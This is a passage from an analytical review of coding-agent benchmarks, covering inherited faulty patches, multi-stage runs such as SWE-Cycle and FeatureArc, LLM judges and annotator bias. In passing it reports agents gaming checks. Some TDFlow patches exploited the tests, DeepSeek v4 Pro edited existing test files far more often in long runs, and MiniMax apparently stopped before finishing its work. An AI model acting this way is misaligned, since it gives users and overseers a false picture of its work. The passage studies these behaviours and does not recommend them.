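The same permission made both models do worse on faulty code. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 81.3% of the tasks, up from 70.7%, and its resolve rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0%. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left it unchanged in 93.6%, up from 77.3%, and its resolve rate fell from 5.3% to 2.9%.

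With the longer instruction, each model resolved only about four fewer tasks, because neither had repaired many to begin with. With the issue text alone, Sonnet 4.6 edited about 44 of the 150 faulty patches and resolved 13 tasks. With the longer instruction, it edited about 28 and resolved 9. Most of the edits it stopped making would not have fixed the bug. The same instruction might prevent more successful repairs by an agent that is better at them.

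Trying to reproduce the bug can mislead an agent when the faulty patch has fixed part of it. In the earlier `mean` example, the user wanted 0 for both an empty list and `None`, but the predecessor handled only the empty list. A successor that tries `mean([])` sees 0, concludes that the bug is fixed and stops. It would have found the fault by trying `mean(None)`. The agent needs to be instructed to check every requirement in the issue, as SWE-Doctor does on untouched code. Neither SWE-Residual nor FixedBench tests such an instruction on inherited patches.

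The project's history can mislead agents in a similar way. On correctly fixed code, Sonnet 4.6 checked the history in 63.8% of the runs where it left the code alone and in 31.4% of those where it made unnecessary edits. A recent commit that addresses the issue is good evidence that the bug is gone if the commit is correct, but an agent that relies on a commit containing a faulty patch could stop too soon.

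### How often would a real successor get no warning?

Users who return to an agent with unfinished work often have a complaint. *FeatureArc* distinguishes four levels of feedback after a failed stage. The user can explain how to fix it, describe what is failing, say only that the stage failed, or say nothing and move on to the next request. SWE-Residual also gives no feedback, but the successor gets the original request again. FixedBench gives slightly more, because the bug report implies that something is wrong.

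Developers often complain about agents' work in ordinary use. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. In sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Sessions that users abandoned entirely are often missing from the data, which probably hides some of the worst failures.

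Blind continuation can still be realistic. Users can complain only about faults they notice, and the inherited states in SWE-Residual pass most of their tests. Baumann and colleagues also record complaints made during a session, while the agent still has the earlier conversation, so their figures don't show how often a new agent learns that earlier work failed. When one agent passes its output directly to another, there may be nobody to complain.

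An agent can miss a fault even when it wrote the code itself and can still see the whole conversation. In *FeatureArc*, agents overlooked their own earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. They noticed it in only 50 stages, but repaired it in 34 of those. Unfamiliarity with another agent's code therefore can't be the only reason for acceptance bias, although FeatureArc's agents were working on a new request and had less reason to re-examine the old one.

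Even a short message saying that verification failed seems to help agents repair a faulty patch. In one experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, an agent that had failed a request got the same request again in a new conversation, along with such a message. Across ten models, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the extra round.

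This setup is close to SWE-Residual with one sentence added. But in the runs without the message, the agent went on to the next request, so the gain may come partly from seeing the old request a second time. In SWE-Residual, agents see the request again without the message and still miss most of the faults, so the message itself probably matters. Running the same agents on the 198 states with the sentence added would show whether it does.

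Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when the feedback named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when the feedback said only that verification had failed. The losses in SWE-Residual are therefore probably larger than a user would see after describing the fault, but they may be realistic for handovers in which nobody has tried the code.

*BOBA* also includes runs in which agents sometimes received a false warning that their correct work had failed. When the warning came in the same conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra changed the code almost every time but broke it in fewer than 2% of cases. Agents that received the warning in a new conversation, and so hadn't written the code, broke a passing test more often, in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases when one in ten correct submissions received a false warning.

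## What changes when one run must cover every stage?

When an agent handles every stage of a task, its mistakes in one stage can affect the next. If it installs the wrong version of a library, its tests may not run, and if its tests are weak, it may stop with a faulty repair. Most of the benchmarks described so far avoid the first problem by supplying a container in which the project already works. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) leaves that setup to the agent as well. The benchmark was released in May 2026 and has 489 tasks. Agents attempt each task in three separate stages, with correct inputs for each, and also in a single run that covers all three.

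### The tasks and the stages

Guan and colleagues started with 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and applied three filters. They asked a language model to write each patch without seeing the issue, and dropped the 128 tasks where it succeeded, because it had probably memorised the answer. They then kept only pull requests that had received a review comment and taken at least a day, which removed 880 tasks. Finally, they ran the official tests before and after the reference patch and dropped 34 tasks whose tests did not behave as expected.

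The filters leave some known problems. The memorisation check removed 124 tasks from Pro and only one from Verified, although OpenAI found memorisation to be much rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified. A model that can't write a patch from nothing may still remember it after reading the issue. The last filter checks that the official tests run reliably, but not that they are fair. Of the 489 tasks, 203 come from Pro, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro tasks are broken. If the same share of these 203 is broken, about 60 of the 489 tasks have a misleading description or bad tests.

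The three separate stages are:

- **Environment.** The agent gets the source code in a container with only the operating system and the programming language installed. It must install and configure everything else the project needs.
- **Code.** The agent gets the issue and a working environment, and writes the patch X.
- **Tests.** The agent gets the issue and the repository with the reference patch X* already applied, and writes tests for the change.

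In the full run, the agent gets only the issue and the bare repository, so when it writes tests it has only its own patch to check them against, and that patch may be wrong. In the separate testing stage, it can read and run the correct code while it writes its tests.

Six models ran in the same agent harness, with 90 minutes for each separate stage and three hours for a full run.

### How SWE-Judge marks a full run

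A fixed script is a poor fit for a full run, because each agent sets up its environment and arranges its tests in its own way. Guan and colleagues therefore built SWE-Judge, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 that works in the container the first agent left behind. It gives each stage a *static score* for what it finds by reading the work and an *execution score* for what happens when it runs the work. Both go from 0 to 2, so a full run can earn 12 points. The judge proceeds as follows:

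1. It reads the environment setup, the tests and the patch, compares them with the reference material, and gives three static scores. These stand whatever happens later.
2. It checks whether the environment starts, whether the project's packages import or build, and whether the test runner can find tests. If the environment doesn't start, the judge stops, and the execution scores for tests and code are both zero.
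3. It runs the agent's tests with the repair removed and again with the repair restored. They should fail the first time because of the bug, and pass the second time.
4. If the agent's tests are poor, it improves them using the official tests.
5. It runs the agent's code against the resulting tests.

One task comes from the forum software NodeBB, which left image files on the server after users removed their profile pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set up the project correctly, and the test runner found 359 tests, so the environment earned 2 + 2. The agent's tests earned 1 + 1. They covered three of the four important situations but not the deletion of a whole account. With the repair removed, the tests failed only because they called a function that no longer existed.

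The judge then wrote its own test for account deletion, which found three leftover files. The agent's code passed the checks for the other three situations but failed this one. The code also deleted only a user's current picture, while the reference patch deletes all the pictures the user has accumulated. It earned 1 + 1 points, bringing the total to 8 out of 12, or 66.7%.

Guan and colleagues count a task as solved only if it earns every point, which is much stricter than the resolve rate used elsewhere. In a task from the feature-flag server Flipt, Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct code and thorough tests but scored 11 out of 12 because its tests used a new field, so they failed to compile on the old code and never reached an assertion. The ordinary fail-to-pass rule would accept those tests. When a task adds something new in a compiled language, any test that refers to it directly will fail to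 compile on the old code, so a good submission may have no natural way to earn every point.

The same rule applies in the separate testing stage. This rule may partly explain why Sonnet 4.6 solved 85.8% of the testing tasks from Verified, which are mostly bug fixes, but only 45.8% of those from Pro, which include many new features.

### Comparing the full run with the separate stages

No model solved more than 13.5% of the tasks in a full run. One baseline for comparison is the product of a model's three separate solve rates, which is the share of tasks it would solve at all three stages if success at each stage were independent of the others.

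| Model | Environment | Code | Tests | Product | Product within source sets | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
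| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 11.8% | 2.2% |

Every model did worse in the full run than the product predicts. The shortfall is large for Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 and small for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7. The first three models solved 66, 60 and 53 tasks, and these counts are too close to rank them.

Assuming independence almost certainly makes the shortfall look too small. Successes at the different stages probably cluster on the same, easier tasks, as successful repairs and tests do in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, so the share of tasks solved at all three stages should be higher than the product of the separate rates. Based on those rates alone, Sonnet 4.6's share could be anywhere from 0% to 40.1%.

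Pro tasks are harder than Verified tasks at every stage, which explains part of the difference in difficulty. The second-last column of the table shows the result of multiplying the stage rates within each set and then averaging over all the tasks. This raises the prediction for Sonnet 4.6 from 21.1% to 24.4%. The correction is crude because it doesn't account for differences between tasks in the same set, so the true figure is probably higher still.

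Every model attempted all three separate stages of the same 489 tasks, so Guan and colleagues could count the tasks on which a model succeeded at all three, without making any assumption. They report the success rate for each stage but not that count.

Kimi K2.5's very low figure seems to have a more specific cause. In a full run, it solved 10.2% of the Multilingual tasks but only 0.4% of the Verified tasks, although the other five models all did best on Verified. Excluding timeouts, Kimi's environment earned full marks on 154 tasks when that stage was run separately, but not in the full run. In 117 of those, only the static score fell, so the environment worked but the judge found gaps in how Kimi had configured it, and losing even one point makes a task unsolved.

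An earlier benchmark, *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on building a project, monitoring it for performance faults, repairing the code and writing tests, in Java and Go. When each stage was a separate task, Claude Code running Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, succeeded on 51.9% of building tasks, 20.6% of monitoring tasks, 23.9% of repair tasks and 13.9% of test-writing tasks. Every agent scored 0% on the tasks that chained all four stages, though there were fewer than 20 of these.

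The product of those four rates is about 0.35%, so even an agent that lost nothing by chaining the stages would probably have solved none of the tasks. This weakens the case for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that agents can't carry information from one stage to the next. An all-or-nothing score also leaves out successes at individual stages. Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes repaired the code or wrote a good test after reaching the wrong diagnosis, because different performance faults can have similar causes in the code.

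### Failures at more than one stage

Most unsuccessful full runs in SWE-Cycle lost points in both the code and the tests, or in all three stages. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which a failure at one stage causes failures at the others.

Much of the pattern follows from how rarely models earn full marks at any stage. Guan and colleagues list how many tasks each model gained and lost at each stage between the two settings. These counts imply that Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on about 70% of environments, 26% of code patches and 33% of test sets in the full run. If results at the three stages were independent, about two-thirds of its unsuccessful runs would still lose points at more than one stage.

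The stages' results are also connected. If the stages were independent, those rates would produce full marks on about 6% of tasks, but Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on 12.3%. A cascade could explain this, but a hard task or a misread issue can also make several stages fail together.

By design, a broken environment reduces the later execution scores to zero. This rule can't explain much about the leading models' results, since their environments earned between 93% and 98% of their execution points. It probably matters a great deal for MiniMax M2.7, whose environments earned only 55.8%.

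### Did writing tests improve the code?

Guan and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the execution scores, which rose sharply for code in the full run. They argue that writing tests directly improves the code, because the agent can write, run and fix in a loop, but that the quality of the tests declines. Each cell below gives the score in the separate stage and then in the full run, as a percentage of the available points.

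| Model | Code, static | Code, execution | Tests, static | Tests, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.0 → 61.4 | 57.2 → 89.7 | 91.0 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 81.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.0 → 61.8 | 53.7 → 89.4 | 85.9 → 70.4 | 82.8 → 82.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1 → 62.9 | 51.8 → 89.0 | 74.4 → 66.0 | 76.4 → 81.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.4 → 58.9 | 51.1 → 80.9 | 80.8 → 56.2 | 82.4 → 71.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 56.2 → 56.2 | 43.4 → 80.1 | 72.9 → 56.3 | 76.9 → 74.0 |
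| MiniMax M2.7 | 52.9 → 31.7 | 43.5 → 43.4 | 52.7 → 26.4 | 55.1 → 35.8 |

The scoring rules in the appendices differ, so the two scores don't measure the same thing, and the rise of more than 30 points is not necessarily remarkable.

| Execution score | Separate stage | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 2 points | all official fail-to-pass tests pass and nothing else breaks | all or almost all of the final tests pass |
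| Code, 1 point | all fail-to-pass tests pass, but something else breaks | some of the final tests pass |
| Code, 0 points | any fail-to-pass test fails, or the tests can't run | every functional test fails, or the environment is unusable |
| Environment, 2 points | the official tests pass | the environment starts, packages import and the runner finds tests |

A full run grades the patch with the agent's own tests unless the judge considers them poor, so the same patch can score higher than it would in the separate stage. In Case A, the agent's patch and test both cover an empty list but not `None`. The patch scores 0 for execution in the separate stage because it fails the official test for `None`. In the full run, it scores 2 if the judge accepts the agent's test, or 1 if the judge adds a check for `None`, because it still passes the other check.

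The published scores suggest that this happened often. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.7% for execution, so it must have earned both points on at least 79% of the tasks, even if it earned one point on all the others. Yet only about 26% of its patches earned full marks when the static score was included. So on more than half of the tasks, the code passed its final tests but the judge read it and found it incomplete or faulty. In the separate stage, that can have happened on at most 17% of tasks.

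*FeatureArc*, where agents also build on their own work, reports a similar gap between the two kinds of test on the same code. The agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but the hidden fail-to-pass tests passed in only 50.4%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 97.3% and 49.4%. Switching from official tests to the agent's own could therefore account for most or all of the rise in SWE-Cycle.

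Experiments that still used the official tests as the standard found much smaller effects. When Chen and colleagues told models to write more or fewer test files, the number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 in 500. In ExecCritic, even tests from a much stronger model added only about five points.

Guan and colleagues say that repeated patching harms the structure of the code, which would explain why static scores fell while execution scores rose. But the static score for code largely measures correctness. A patch loses a point for missing an important edge case or fixing only part of the problem, faults that official tests would have caught. In the full run, a patch earns the second point only if its changes are minimal and closely follow the direction of the reference patch, a requirement that isn't stated for the separate stage. Part of the fall in static scores may therefore come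 from this stricter rule.

Running the official tests on the full-run patches in the ready-made containers from the separate code stage would settle the question, because both sets of patches would then be evaluated with the same tests in the same environment.

The improvement in environments has a similar problem. Sonnet 4.6's execution score rose from 85.0% to 97.6%, but according to the appendix, only the separate stage requires the official tests to pass, while full runs use a lighter check. The main text describes the lighter check for the separate stage too. *EnvPilot* (2026), which tests agents on environment setup, rejects this kind of check because only running the tests can show that the environment supports the project.

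### Removing one stage

Guan and colleagues also removed one stage at a time from the full run. Removing any stage lowered the scores for the remaining stages, and removing the tests sharply lowered the scores for both the environment and the code. They conclude that an agent's ability to check its work is a major factor in its success.

The same objection applies to the result for code. If the agent writes no tests, the judge has none to reuse and presumably must run the code against the official tests or tests of its own. Those are probably harder to pass than tests the agent wrote to fit its own patch, so the score could fall even if the code stayed the same.

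The environment result is better evidence because the judge checks the environment independently of the quality of the agent's tests. An agent that has to run tests will notice a missing package and install it, while one that only edits code may never find out. This benefit is plausible, though more modest than better repairs.

### Why did the tests get worse?

On 193 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for its tests in the separate stage but lost them in the full run. The reverse happened on 27 tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that models write trivial tests around their own code to finish quickly, but in an appendix they instead mention declining attention towards the end of a long run.

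Trivial tests don't explain most of Sonnet's losses. Excluding timeouts, in 74% of the cases where its tests fell short of full marks, the execution score was still perfect, meaning the tests failed on the old code because of the bug and passed on the patched code. Only the static score fell, usually because the tests covered too few situations or made imprecise checks.

A simpler explanation is that the agent can no longer see the correct code. In the separate stage, the agent can see from the reference patch which cases the developers handled, and the judge rewards tests that cover the same cases as the official tests. In the full run, an agent that forgot a case in its patch is likely to forget it in its tests too.

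The execution scores for tests also measure something different in the full run. In the published examples, the judge removes and restores the agent's own repair rather than the reference patch, so it checks the tests (T) on the unrepaired code (R) and on the code with the agent's repair (R∘X), but not on the code with the reference patch (R∘X*). The mistaken test in Case B, which expects `None` for an empty list, would earn full execution marks because the agent's patch returns `None`. This could explain why GPT-5.4's execution score for tests rose by five points while its static score fell by eight.

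The agents may also have put less work into each stage. Sonnet 4.6's median full run produced 11,000 tokens of output in 11.7 minutes, while its medians for the three separate stages add up to 15,800 tokens and 22.3 minutes. Some of that reduction is harmless, since an agent needs to explore the repository only once. MiniMax M2.7, however, seems to have often stopped before doing all the work. Its median full run produced fewer tokens than any single stage and took less than half the time of its shortest stage.

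### How far can the judge be trusted?

Human annotators found SWE-Judge's verdicts correct for 95.6% of code submissions, 96.9% of full runs and over 99% of environments and tests. On the full runs, the annotators gave six scores of their own to one submission per task, and 2,877 of the 2,903 scores matched the judge's exactly.

Such close agreement is surprising for scores that depend on opinion, such as whether a change is minimal. The annotators probably weren't blind to the judge's scores. For the separate stages, they had the judge's scores and reasoning in front of them when they decided whether the judge or a script was right. For the full runs, they also marked where the judge had scored too high or too low, so they must have seen its scores at some point.

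People tend to adopt suggestions they can see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks, in which those who saw a language model's suggestions moved their own labels towards them. Using those labels to evaluate the model made it look much more accurate. The SWE-Cycle annotators were professionals who spent about an hour on each task, so the effect may have been weaker, but it would still have increased agreement.

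Other studies avoid the problem. In *FeatureArc*, the first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 89.4% to 97.2% of the labels that describe an agent's behaviour. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the model that decides whether a patch is correct is given the reference patch and the official tests, but not the test results or any judge's verdict.

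Guan and colleagues also report that when the judge and a script disagreed, people sided with the judge in 98.6% of 371 cases. However, the script seems to have been a weak point of comparison. In one example from Teleport, a tool for secure remote access, all 13 fail-to-pass tests passed, but the script gave zero because the agent had edited different files from the developers. In a Django example, the script gave full marks although five pass-to-pass tests failed. The standard SWE-bench rule would not have produced either score. Nearly a third of all disagreements came from breakdowns, such as a build tool timing out, that better maintenance of the script could fix.

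The judge's reliance on the reference patch is harder to assess. When Guan and colleagues withheld the patch, code scores in full runs rose from 64.3% to 82.7%, almost entirely because static scores rose. They conclude that the judge overlooks faults when it has nothing to compare with. But the judge may also penalise patches for differing from the reference when it has one. In the separate code stage, withholding the reference raised scores by only 4.4 points. Judging a patch without a reference should be about equally hard in both settings, so the larger rise in full runs may be partly due to the extra requirement in their rules that patches follow the reference.

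To rule out such a penalty, Guan and colleagues counted how often the judge failed a submission that the script had passed, which happened in at most 0.3% of cases. But the script's tests come from the same developers as the reference patch, and this count would miss any correct alternative that both the script and the judge rejected.

In one Django task the reference clearly helped. With it, the judge recognised a new template filter as equivalent to the developers' version and gave it 4 out of 4. Without it, the judge gave 1 out of 4, partly because the agent had left merge-conflict markers in a test file. (A maintainer would probably have objected to those too.)

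It is also unclear how often the judge ran the code. According to a breakdown of its actions, the judge ran tests in 45.7% of full-run evaluations and used its own test scripts in 34.6%. Code execution scores average about 79% across the six models, so at least about 79% of evaluations must have received a score above zero. The two kinds of run can account for all of these scores only if they almost never occurred in the same evaluation, but they did occur together in the NodeBB example. Either the breakdown misses some test runs or the judge gave some execution scores without running any tests.

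Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the judge left the ranking of the models unchanged on a sample of 414 tasks. Solve rates in the separate stages differed by less than three percentage points, but the rate for full runs fell by a third, from 6.3% to 4.2%. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the headline figure of 13.5%, which a different judge could lower considerably.

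## Should a later stage start from the agent's own work?

A benchmark can start a later stage from the agent's own earlier work or from a correct reference version. Starting from the agent's work shows what a user would end up with, but the score then mixes skill at the later stage with the effects of earlier mistakes. A reference version lets researchers measure the later stage separately, though a real user wouldn't have one. Researchers therefore need to run the same tasks both ways.

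### Four measures

A is what the agent produced at the earlier stage of a task, such as its tests, and A* is the reference version. The value of success(A) is 1 if the later stage succeeds when it starts from A, and 0 otherwise. The value of passed is 1 if A met the standard for the earlier stage, and 0 otherwise. Each sum (Σ) runs over all N tasks.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
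| Carried-forward rate | Σ success(A) / N | how often the agent finishes correctly on top of its own earlier work |
| Reset rate | Σ success(A*) / N | how well the agent does the later stage when its input is correct |
| Passed-only rate | Σ (passed × success(A)) / Σ passed | how often a run that has gone well so far continues to go well |
| Replay effect | Σ (success(A*) − success(A)) / N | how much the agent's own version of one earlier output costs |

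When there is only one earlier stage, the replay effect is the reset rate minus the carried-forward rate. If there are several, a reset replaces all of their outputs, while a replay replaces only one. For example, in a run that covers the environment, the tests and the repair, as in SWE-Cycle, a researcher could supply reference tests and keep the agent's own environment.

### An example with 100 tasks

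Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, writing tests first and then a repair. Its tests are valid on 60 tasks. The repair succeeds on 45 of those 60, and on 10 of the other 40. The researchers then rerun the repair stage on all 100 tasks, giving the agent reference tests, and 65 repairs succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages succeed | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Carried-forward rate | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
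| Passed-only rate | 45 / 60 | 75% |
| Reset rate | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Replay effect | 65% − 55% | 10 points |

The 75% overstates the repair stage's success rate because it leaves out the 40 tasks on which the agent wrote bad tests, and those tasks are probably harder. A clear issue in a simple part of the code makes both the test and the repair easier to write. If bad tests were the only problem on those 40 tasks, reference tests would raise their success rate to 75%, for a total of 75 repairs, but the actual total is 65. If the first 60 tasks still give 45 repairs, the other 40 give 20, or 50%. Bad tests would then account for half of the gap between 25% and 75%, and harder tasks for the other half.

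The 10-point gain doesn't have this problem, because the agent and the tasks stay the same and only the tests change. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, it therefore measures how much the agent's weak tests reduce its repair success. It is a net figure, so it could come from 15 repairs that succeed only with the reference tests and 5 that succeed only with the agent's own.

### Replays with real agents

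*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like this example on SWE-bench Verified. The system revises a patch until it passes a given set of tests or the attempts run out. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests when the system had to produce its own. The carried-forward rate was 68.0%, compared with 94.3% when the developers' tests were supplied, a replay effect of 26.3 points. The passed-only rate, measured on tasks where all the generated tests were valid, was 93.3%.

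Han and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference who writes the tests as long as they are valid. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, since the 93.3% covers only the tasks where test writing went well. The system also had an advantage in reaching 94.3%, because it could keep working until it passed the developers' tests, and the same tests decided the score. Three programmers read all the patches and found only three that exploited the tests, and those three counted as failures. But the developers' tests can contain requirements that the issue leaves out, so part of the 26.3 points may be due to vague issues.

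In ExecCritic, the repair agent saw test results but not the tests' code. Replacing the original Qwen model's tests with the hidden ones added only about 12 points.

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of information that an agent normally has to find for itself. It gave the agent a correct version of one kind at a time: tests that reproduce the bug, tests of existing behaviour, the places to edit, the chain of function calls that leads to the fault, or the functions that the reference patch uses. Tests that reproduce the bug helped most on all three benchmarks. Only 20.5% of the reproduction tests that agents wrote themselves captured the issue fully, and 55.5% missed some cases.

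To check whether the reference tests revealed answers, the researchers replaced the test code with a plain-language summary that left out the assertions. The benefit fell by only 4%, so they conclude that it came from clearer requirements. This rules out copying from the assertions but not the problem of vague issues, because a summary of the hidden tests can still include a requirement that the issue never states.

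Supplying two kinds of information together helped considerably more than supplying either alone, and the combined gain did not equal the sum of the separate gains. Adding up replay effects measured one stage at a time therefore can't explain an agent's total loss.

### FeatureArc builds one feature in stages

*FeatureArc*, from October 2026, uses the carried-forward approach throughout. Its 73 tasks come from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages in all. To build a task, the researchers took a finished version of the project, removed the changes that belonged to the feature, and put them back one stage at a time. This gave them a reference version of the code before and after every stage, which they used to check the hidden tests.

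At each stage the agent gets a description of the required behaviour and the exact names and signatures to use. It works on its own code in one continuous session, for up to four hours per stage. After each stage, hidden tests check the new and existing behaviour, but the agent never learns the result, and a failed stage is not rolled back. At the end, another set of tests checks the whole feature on the final code.

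The table shows four of the ten agents and the pooled result for all ten. The middle column is a passed-only rate.

| Agent | First stage | Later stages, if all earlier ones passed | Whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 79.2% | 49.3% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 75.0% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 66.2% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 61.5% | 17.8% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 70.1% | 28.5% |

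Where the rate in the middle column goes up, the likely reason is that the tasks the agent finds hard have already dropped out, not that the agent gets better as a feature grows. Claude Opus 5.5, which fails the fewest first stages and so loses the fewest tasks, is the only one of the four whose rate goes down.

In most runs, the agent failed at one of the first two stages. It failed the first stage and never recovered in 36.2% of all runs, and first failed at the second stage in another 20.7%. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. Agents completed the whole feature in 44.4% of runs on two-stage tasks, but in only 1.5% of runs on tasks with five or more stages.

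Passing the last stage's tests does not reliably show that the whole feature works. The agent passed those tests in 273 runs, but in 69 of them (25.3%) the feature as a whole still failed. Few of the failures came from breaking behaviour that had worked. When every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour, the final code failed the whole-feature version of those tests in only 7.3% of runs.

Agents passed the next stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task still gives 72.6% and 29.0%, so task difficulty explains little of the gap. Differences between agents may explain more, because the agents that passed the earlier stage are probably stronger on average. The researchers also traced individual failures and found that a defect left over from an earlier stage contributed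 to 72.9% of the failed later stages and was the only cause in 47.1%.

These figures make it very likely that earlier mistakes cause later failures, but they don't show how large the effect is. To measure that, the same agent would have to attempt the same stage starting from the reference code. *FeatureArc* has a reference version for every stage but reports no such runs, and refers to EvoCode-Bench for a comparison with reset starts.

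### What happens when the code is reset

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds of requests each. In the carried-forward condition, an agent keeps its own code from round to round. Its run ends at the first failed round, and every later round scores zero. Each agent gets four attempts, and a round counts if any attempt passes it. In the reset condition, the agent gets one attempt at each round, starting from the reference code.

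Most agents' reset scores were 22 to 40 points higher than their scores when they had to build on their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reset score, 78.9%, but came third without resets, with 44.0%.

The gap doesn't measure how much the agents' own code held them back, because the stopping rule can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose an agent passes 80% of rounds from the reference code, and its own correct code is just as good a starting point. Over eight rounds, one attempt that ends at the first failure would earn on average

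(0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁸) / 8 ≈ 42%

Four attempts would bring this back to about 80% if failures were completely random, but wouldn't help if the agent always failed the same rounds. Real agents are somewhere in between.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It links 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, mostly of three bugs, in which the repairs touch the same files, functions or classes. An agent attempts every bug whether or not it fixed the earlier ones, starting both from its own code and from the developers' code. Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents resolved an average of 58.9% of the bugs from the developers' code and 36.5% from their own, and the gap widened for bugs later in the chain.

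| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | developers' | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | its own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | developers' | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | its own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Both conditions start from the same code on the first bug, and their rates are almost equal. With resets, the later bugs were no harder than the first, so their position in the chain doesn't explain the decline.

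Yet the share of chains in which an agent repaired every bug fell only slightly, from an average of 20.0% with resets to 17.0% without. When every earlier repair is correct, the agent's own code is nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code. Starting from the agent's code does harm mainly in chains that already contain a failure, which can't count as complete anyway. Building on the agent's own work therefore matters less to a user who needs the whole chain repaired than to one who wants as many bugs repaired as possible, since it lowered the share of individual bugs repaired by 22 points.

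Jin and colleagues also examined 663 individual failures on second and third bugs. These seem to be only part of the total, since the published rates imply about 900 across the seven models. In 318 of the 663 (48%), the same model resolved the bug when it started from the developers' code. Where the researchers could trace the cause to one shared file, the agent had usually changed too little at an earlier step. It had changed too much about a ninth as often.

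Some of those omissions may not be the agent's fault. In one chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' patch for an earlier bug changed five files, but only two of them appeared in the issue. The agent changed those two, and a later test failed because it relied on the changes to the other three. Jin and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes can't infer from an earlier issue what a later test will need. Resetting also supplies the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which may help the agent understand the code. The 22-point loss therefore includes effects other than the agent's mistakes.

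The selection of chains also favours resets, because the researchers kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had resolved more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code. This makes sense if the aim is to study carried-over damage, but it means that 58.9% is not a typical success rate.

A long conversation seems to do less harm than faulty code. In ChainSWE, agents that also kept the conversation from earlier bugs resolved 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% without it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The agents kept the conversation and their personal files for up to 40 tasks in a row, but started each task from the correct version of the repository. The average success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by less than a percentage point.

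DeepSeek v4 Pro lost between 5.3 and 6.3 points in each of three settings, two of which used personal-assistant tasks instead of code. On SWE-Bench Pro it also edited existing test files about ten times as often as it did in separate sessions. GPT-5.4 became less consistent, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. The contents of the history may matter too, since the losses were larger in *Switch-SWE*, where the conversation was full of other unfinished tasks.

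### The newest request and everything before it

Real users usually say something when a feature doesn't work. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models this kind of feedback on 61 tasks with two to eight stages. Each stage adds one or more groups of related requirements, and the earlier ones remain in force. The researchers score the code W after stage i in two ways:

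newest request works = 1 if W passes the tests for the requirements added at stage i

everything works = 1 if W passes the tests for all requirements from stages 1 to i, and the project's original behaviour still works

One task extends the drawing program Excalidraw. The user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. An agent can fulfill the later request while the menu still fails to create some shapes, so the feature as a whole doesn't work.

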